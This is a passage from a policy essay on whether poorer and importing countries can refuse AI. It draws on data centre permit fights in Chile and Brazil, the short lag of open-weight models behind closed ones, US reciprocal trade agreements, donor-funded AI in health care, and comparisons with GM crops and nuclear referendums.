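| Donors | Moderate: some projects need public loans | Weak: most users pay for themselves or pay nothing | Weak: the download is free | Strong where aid pays for the public service |
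| Trade | Mixed: the investor's government may object, but there are no sales yet to lose | Mostly helps the supplier, which has sales to defend | Hardly matters: there are few sales to defend | Mostly helps the supplier, especially where a treaty recognises American approvals |

### Data centres: Cerrillos and Pecém

Like the Bataan reactor, a data centre depends on local permits, and its need for water can worry the neighbours.

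Google planned a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, and received its first authorisation in early 2020, according to The Star's *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks* (2024). Chile was in a long drought, and after an early court fight Google revealed that the centre would use 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, according to Semafor's *Chile Google data center gets permit partially revoked*. The municipality and a group of residents challenged the permit in court.

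In February 2022 Google proposed cooling the servers with air, so it would no longer need groundwater from its three wells. The municipality and 13 residents then withdrew from the case, leaving one resident to continue it, according to Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos v. Evaluation Commission of the Metropolitan Region*. In February 2024 an environmental court partly upheld the remaining claim. Rappler's *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks environmental checks* reports that the court wanted the assessment to cover how climate change would affect Santiago's aquifer and, if appropriate, to consider the new cooling system. That September, Google dropped the original application and said it would start again with an air-cooled centre on the same site, according to bne IntelliNews' *Google scraps $200mn Chile data centre plan over environmental concerns* (2024).

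The opponents protected the water but did not stop Google from keeping the site. Google had offered its main concession two years before the ruling, so public pressure and the risk of losing in court probably mattered more than the ruling itself. The last resident won a new assessment, which gave everyone another chance to object. But the campaign had been about water, and most of its members left once Google stopped asking for it. Air cooling usually uses more electricity, so part of the environmental burden probably moved from the aquifer to the power grid.

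TikTok's planned data centre in Brazil has also met opposition. In December 2025 the company announced that it would invest more than 200 billion reais (about $38 billion) in the project, near the port of Pecém in the north-eastern state of Ceará. The Anacé, an indigenous people who live nearby, said that nobody had properly consulted them and that they feared for their water supply. A court can examine their complaint about consultation, because Brazil has signed an international convention that requires governments to consult indigenous peoples. But the investment is almost 190 times the size of the one in Cerrillos, so the authorities have far more reason to defend it.

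Neither centre was only for AI, but one built only for AI would need the same kinds of permit. Refusing a centre also costs a government less than refusing a reactor cost the Philippines, as long as the company is spending its own money. A government that refuses before construction loses jobs and taxes but doesn't have to pay for an idle building.

### Why people can still use AI without a local data centre

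When someone in Santiago asks a chatbot a question, a computer in another country can answer it. The distance adds a fraction of a second, which hardly matters when the chatbot takes several seconds to write its answer. Chileans could therefore go on using Google's services whatever happened in Cerrillos. The company already had another data centre in Santiago and has many more abroad.

The data centre site at Pecém is in an export zone, so the Anacé would live beside a building that mainly serves people in other countries. Stopping it would spare them the local harm, which may be all they want, but it would do little for campaigners who object to AI's effects on schools or jobs.

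Refusing a data centre can weaken a government's control over AI, because officials can inspect computers in their own country and judges can order the owners to preserve or delete data. Kenya's data commissioner found it harder to check what Worldcoin had done with iris scans sent abroad. Campaigners for local control of AI may therefore want a data centre that environmental campaigners are trying to stop.

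### Open-weight models: a ban that is about three months too late

An open-weight model is more like smuggled soya seed, because every copy works as well as the original.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measured how much users give up by relying on downloadable (open-weight) models. The best one on 3 December 2026 was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a combined index of tests 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi's gap had been 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

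Three months is probably near the low end. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The estimate also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public test questions, intentionally or not, which inflates some models' scores.

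Even ten months is a short time for a national ban. If a government blocked every hosted AI service tomorrow, people could still use downloadable models about as good as the best closed ones from earlier in 2026. If it wanted to keep out a dangerous ability that had just appeared in a closed model, it might have only a few months before a downloadable model could do the same. After that, it would have to search people's computers. This would be harder than finding the cotton in Gujarat, where officials could test plants in the field, because a model on a private computer gives no outward sign.

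Hardware requirements give the state some control over open models. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Even at four bits each, they take up about 550 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Most people who want to use the strongest open models must rent computing power or use a company that runs the models for them. A government can regulate that company if it is in the country, and try to block it if it is abroad. Smaller models run on laptops, and though weaker, they keep getting better.

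Closed models still have an advantage over open ones. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, argues that closed models keep "unlocking even more valuable tasks", while open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it. A block on hosted services would therefore be a real loss for people who need the best model, and some of them would look for a way around it, but other users would barely notice.

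A campaign against open-weight models will usually do better by trying to restrict their use than by trying to keep them out of the country. A government can't find every copy, but it can forbid hospitals to let a model choose treatments, or punish anyone who uses one to make sexual images of children. Enforcing these rules requires someone who can be held responsible, such as a hospital manager, and evidence of what that person did.

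### What the new American trade agreements would forbid

In 2025 and 2026 the United States signed ten Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, with partners including Malaysia, Indonesia, Bangladesh and Argentina. All ten include a promise not to discriminate against American digital products, and nine extend it to digital services, according to CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, hopes the clauses will become a template.

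The *Malaysia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) has clauses that could affect a campaign against AI. Malaysia promises not to discriminate against American digital services, though a footnote preserves its right "to regulate in the public interest". It must allow data to cross "trusted borders" for business, with appropriate protections. It cannot require American companies to hand over source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business, but a regulator may demand source code for a specific investigation.

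If the agreement comes into force, it would probably affect possible measures as follows.

| Measure in Malaysia | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Block American chatbots but leave similar Chinese ones available | Forbidden, unless there is a good public-interest reason |
| Block any chatbot that makes sexual images of children | Allowed |
| Block all hosted AI services | Disputed, because most of the companies it hurt might be American |
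| Make companies hand over source code before they can enter the market | Forbidden |
| Demand source code while investigating a particular harm | Allowed |
| Keep AI out of government offices | Allowed if it applies to every supplier |

The third row is the most important for a campaign that wants a complete ban. The clause on digital taxes forbids discrimination "in law or in fact", which would cover a tax that formally applied to everyone but fell mostly on American companies. The clause on digital services doesn't include those words, so Malaysia could argue that a ban on AI from every country is not discrimination. The United States could argue that it is if nearly all the banned services are American.

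No independent tribunal would settle that argument, though better evidence might persuade American officials. Mexico's maize case went to a panel, which ruled against Mexico but explained what evidence a health rule needed. Under the Malaysian agreement, a government that thinks the other has broken its promise should seek talks "when practicable", and may then act under its own law. The agreement also leaves the United States free to impose extra tariffs for other reasons.

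The agreements differ in detail. The *Indonesia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) has no public-interest footnote in its digital clause, but Indonesia can leave on 30 days' notice, compared with 180 for Malaysia. In Bangladesh, a dispute over a chatbot could lead to garment workers losing their jobs because, as CCIA points out, the United States may restore its 2025 tariff on everything the country exports if talks over a breach fail.

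### Promises that may not yet be law

After signing, each country must still complete its own legal procedures and notify the other before these agreements take effect. Malaysia signed in October 2025, but its trade minister said in July 2026 that the government would consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). Five opposition members have sued over the agreement, and the government has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026).

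Indonesia signed its trade agreement with the United States on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Indonesia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the two countries would carry out their domestic procedures in the coming weeks. It isn't clear whether they have finished. In *US trade push rings alarm on data sovereignty, media control*, Khalisha (2026) reported warnings from Indonesian civil society and industry groups that the deal could weaken local control over data and favour American technology companies.

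The agreements have also become less attractive to the countries that signed them. Malaysia accepted the digital clauses in a deal that capped US tariffs on its goods at 19%. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and the administration has been preparing new ones to replace some of them (Free Malaysia Today, *Trump administration set to unveil new tariffs after excess industrial capacity probe*, 2026). Malaysia's trade minister said in December that the total US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28% (Free Malaysia Today, *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari*, 2026). Trade between the two countries grew by 10.1% in the first four months of 2026, although the agreement had not been ratified (The Star, *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament*, 2026).

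This probably makes Malaysia's government more cautious about ignoring the digital clauses for now, though it might seem to free it to do so. Malaysia is one of 14 economies facing proposed tariffs of 15% to 35%, and it will ask Washington to respect the 19% ceiling in talks that run until March 2027, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026). Blocking a popular American AI service during those talks would give Washington an easy reason to refuse. Mexico was in a similar position when it withdrew its maize rules in February 2025.

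Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026, after signing the agreement. A short block over a specific harm is easy to justify under the public-interest footnote, and defending Grok's images would have been awkward for Washington. A permanent ban on AI in general would be much harder to justify.

### AI inside scanners, cars and phones

Regulators usually control AI built into other products, such as medical scanners and cars, at the approval stage, when they decide whether the product is safe enough to sell.

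Indonesia has agreed to give up part of that control. Under an annex to its agreement with the United States, it must accept American vehicles that meet American safety standards, and it must accept approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as sufficient evidence that an American-made medical device meets Indonesian requirements. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, mostly for reading scans. If the agreement is in force, an Indonesian campaign would struggle to stop such a device at the approval stage, even with evidence that the software worked less well on Indonesian patients.

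Hospitals would still not have to buy products with built-in AI. Public purchasing is a better way to control these products because the state can decline one without banning it, and can ask for test results from local patients before signing a contract. Both agreements exempt government purchasing from the rule against demanding access to technology. The state could therefore write inspection rights into its contracts, though companies might charge more or decline to bid.

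### Who pays for AI in public services

Poorer governments often rely on outside money for new health and education systems, and suppliers and foundations are now paying for AI. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced $50 million in funding, technology and support for AI in African primary health care, starting in Rwanda. They aim to reach 1,000 clinics by 2028. A health ministry that refused would lose the funding and support as well as the software, and this might hurt patients more than the officials who refused.

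The United States also wants to finance exports of AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data systems, models and applications from American companies. Under the order, agencies are to offer chosen packages support such as loans and loan guarantees. In its agreements with Malaysia and Indonesia, the United States also committed to consider financing investment in "critical sectors" through its Export-Import Bank and another lender. Neither agreement mentions AI in that clause, but both list telecommunications and infrastructure among the areas for American investment.

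A country that borrows to buy an AI package could face a smaller version of the Philippines' problem with Bataan, whose biggest creditor was the same Export-Import Bank. If the country later decides the system is harmful, it can switch the system off but will still owe the money. A campaign therefore has most influence before the government signs the loan. It could ask for the right to cancel if the system fails an independent test, and the right to replace the model without replacing everything else.

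Competition between suppliers helps a government refuse any particular one, as Zambia could refuse American maize when other donors offered non-GM food. A ministry that dislikes the terms of an American AI package can look at Chinese models such as Kimi, whose weights are free to download. But changing suppliers does nothing for people who don't want AI in the clinic at all. A donor willing to pay for more nurses instead would help them.

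### No country has yet voted on refusing AI

As of December 2026, refusing AI does not appear to have been a main issue in any national election. Candidates have argued about regulating AI and about its effect on jobs, which is different from promising to keep it out.

Corazon Aquino could promise not to run one plant, and voters could check whether she had kept her word. A candidate who promised to refuse AI would have to explain whether that included translation apps, fraud checks at banks and the software in new phones. Many voters use some of these and would not want to lose them. A promise about a single data centre or government system would be much closer to Aquino's. An election might therefore stop a project like the one in Pecém, if enough voters cared, but it is hard to imagine one keeping AI out of a country.

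### Harm that a country cannot refuse

Sri Lanka's pesticide bans worked because the poison had to be in the country to kill anyone there. A national refusal can similarly reduce the harm from local uses of AI, such as fake sexual images of local people or a faulty system for deciding who gets benefits. It can't remove the risk from systems built and run abroad.

In 1978, Austrians voted narrowly against starting a finished nuclear reactor at Zwentendorf, and it has never operated. The vote prevented an accident there but gave Austrians no control over Soviet reactors, and in 1986 fallout from Chernobyl contaminated Austrian farmland.

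AI could also affect outsiders in more ordinary ways. The Philippines has more than a million people working in call centres and similar services, mostly for foreign clients. If it banned every AI system, those clients could still replace Filipino workers with AI run in the United States. A criminal abroad could use AI to attack a Philippine bank. Refusing to use a future system would give a country little protection if that system escaped its developers' control.

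Defenders of refusal have three replies to this. One is that importing countries could act together. Unlike the southern African countries that needed non-GM maize in 2002, they would not use up each other's substitutes. But they would have to stay united while the United States negotiated with each of them separately, as it did for the ten trade agreements. Malaysia has also agreed to consult Washington before joining another country in a digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests".

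Countries can also let AI in on conditions. A government could require a company to publish safety tests or report serious incidents, and these duties could affect how the company builds its models everywhere. But a supplier may satisfy one country with a local version, as xAI offered to do for the Philippines. Restricting the images a chatbot will make there doesn't affect how the company trains its next model. To influence training, a condition has to cover training, and the market has to be valuable enough that the company would rather comply than leave. The European Union's market may be valuable enough. Malaysia's alone probably isn't, but the combined market of a group of large importers might be.

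The last reply is that one country can set an example. Malaysia and the Philippines soon followed Indonesia in blocking Grok, and Europe's restrictions on GM crops influenced governments and exporters in Africa. So far, though, countries have copied only limits on use. The countries where companies develop AI would still have to copy those limits and extend them to development.

Joint conditions seem the most promising of these, because people can keep the technology and suppliers are able to meet the conditions. But they can only indirectly reduce danger from AI developed elsewhere.

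### Do poorer countries lose most by refusing?

Rich countries can turn down a useful technology and still have plenty of doctors and teachers. Robert Paarlberg made a similar argument about GM crops in Africa, and it may be stronger for AI, which can give advice where there are no specialists.

A study in Kenya provides some evidence that a country would lose a useful tool by blocking all hosted AI services. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians who had an AI assistant to check their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI was assessing its own technology, and the study did not find a clear improvement in how patients fared, but fewer errors are still worth having.

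The objection is strongest against a complete ban. A government that keeps AI out of benefit decisions can still allow it in clinics, just as Sri Lanka banned a few insecticides and left farmers with others. Open-weight models also make it easier to refuse a particular foreign service, since hospitals may be able to run a slightly older model themselves. They would need computers to run it on, so a country that had also refused every data centre would have fewer substitutes.

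Refusing a technology has often hurt poor people most, even when the refusal was narrow, as with India's rule against Free Basics. Before trying to refuse an AI service that poor people use, a campaign should find out what they would use instead, preferably by asking them.

### What earlier comparisons with AI leave out

Charlie Harrison has written two studies that draw lessons for AI from earlier protests, *Go Mobilize* and *Efficacy of AI Activism*. For the first, which is more thorough, Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops in Europe and surveyed six historians, but spent only about ten hours on movements against AI. *Go Mobilize* concludes that protests would struggle to win an American AI pause in the short run, mainly because they lack political allies.

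Some of the findings in *Go Mobilize* apply to importing countries too. European opinion turned against GM food after unrelated events, such as mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, and existing campaign groups were ready to use the public's alarm. The anger over Grok's images seems to have worked in a similar way, though the South-East Asian governments hardly needed a campaign. *Go Mobilize* also describes how pressure on supermarkets removed GM ingredients from European shops within about a year. Campaigners in an importing country could likewise press local companies that buy AI, such as banks and telephone carriers, which care more about local customers than a developer in California does.

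*Go Mobilize* suggests that a pause might not hurt consumers much, because restricting the training of future models would not take away the ones they already use. This argument applies less well to an importing country, which can only limit use, so its citizens lose the service immediately. Refusing AI is therefore more like the Thai ban on glyphosate, where farmers and feed mills could see at once what they would lose, than like Europe's refusal of GM food, where shoppers lost very little.

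European countries could also use their votes in the European Union to hold up approvals of GM crops for every member state, and in June 1999 several of them refused to approve any new ones. Countries that import AI, such as Malaysia and Kenya, have no vote on what American or Chinese companies develop.

*Efficacy of AI Activism* covers more technologies in less depth, and nearly all its cases come from rich countries. The exception is Kazakhstan's decision to give up nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. Harrison guesses that protest raised the chance of success there by only 5 to 15 percentage points.

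A more useful case for importers is SCoPEx, a Harvard project to study whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet. The researchers planned to test a balloon in northern Sweden in 2021, but called off the flight after the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, objected. Harvard ended the project in 2024. Harrison guesses that protest added 30 to 60 percentage points to the chance of cancellation. Local opponents helped end a foreign project, but it was a small university experiment with little money at stake, whereas an AI company that loses one site usually has the money to build on another.
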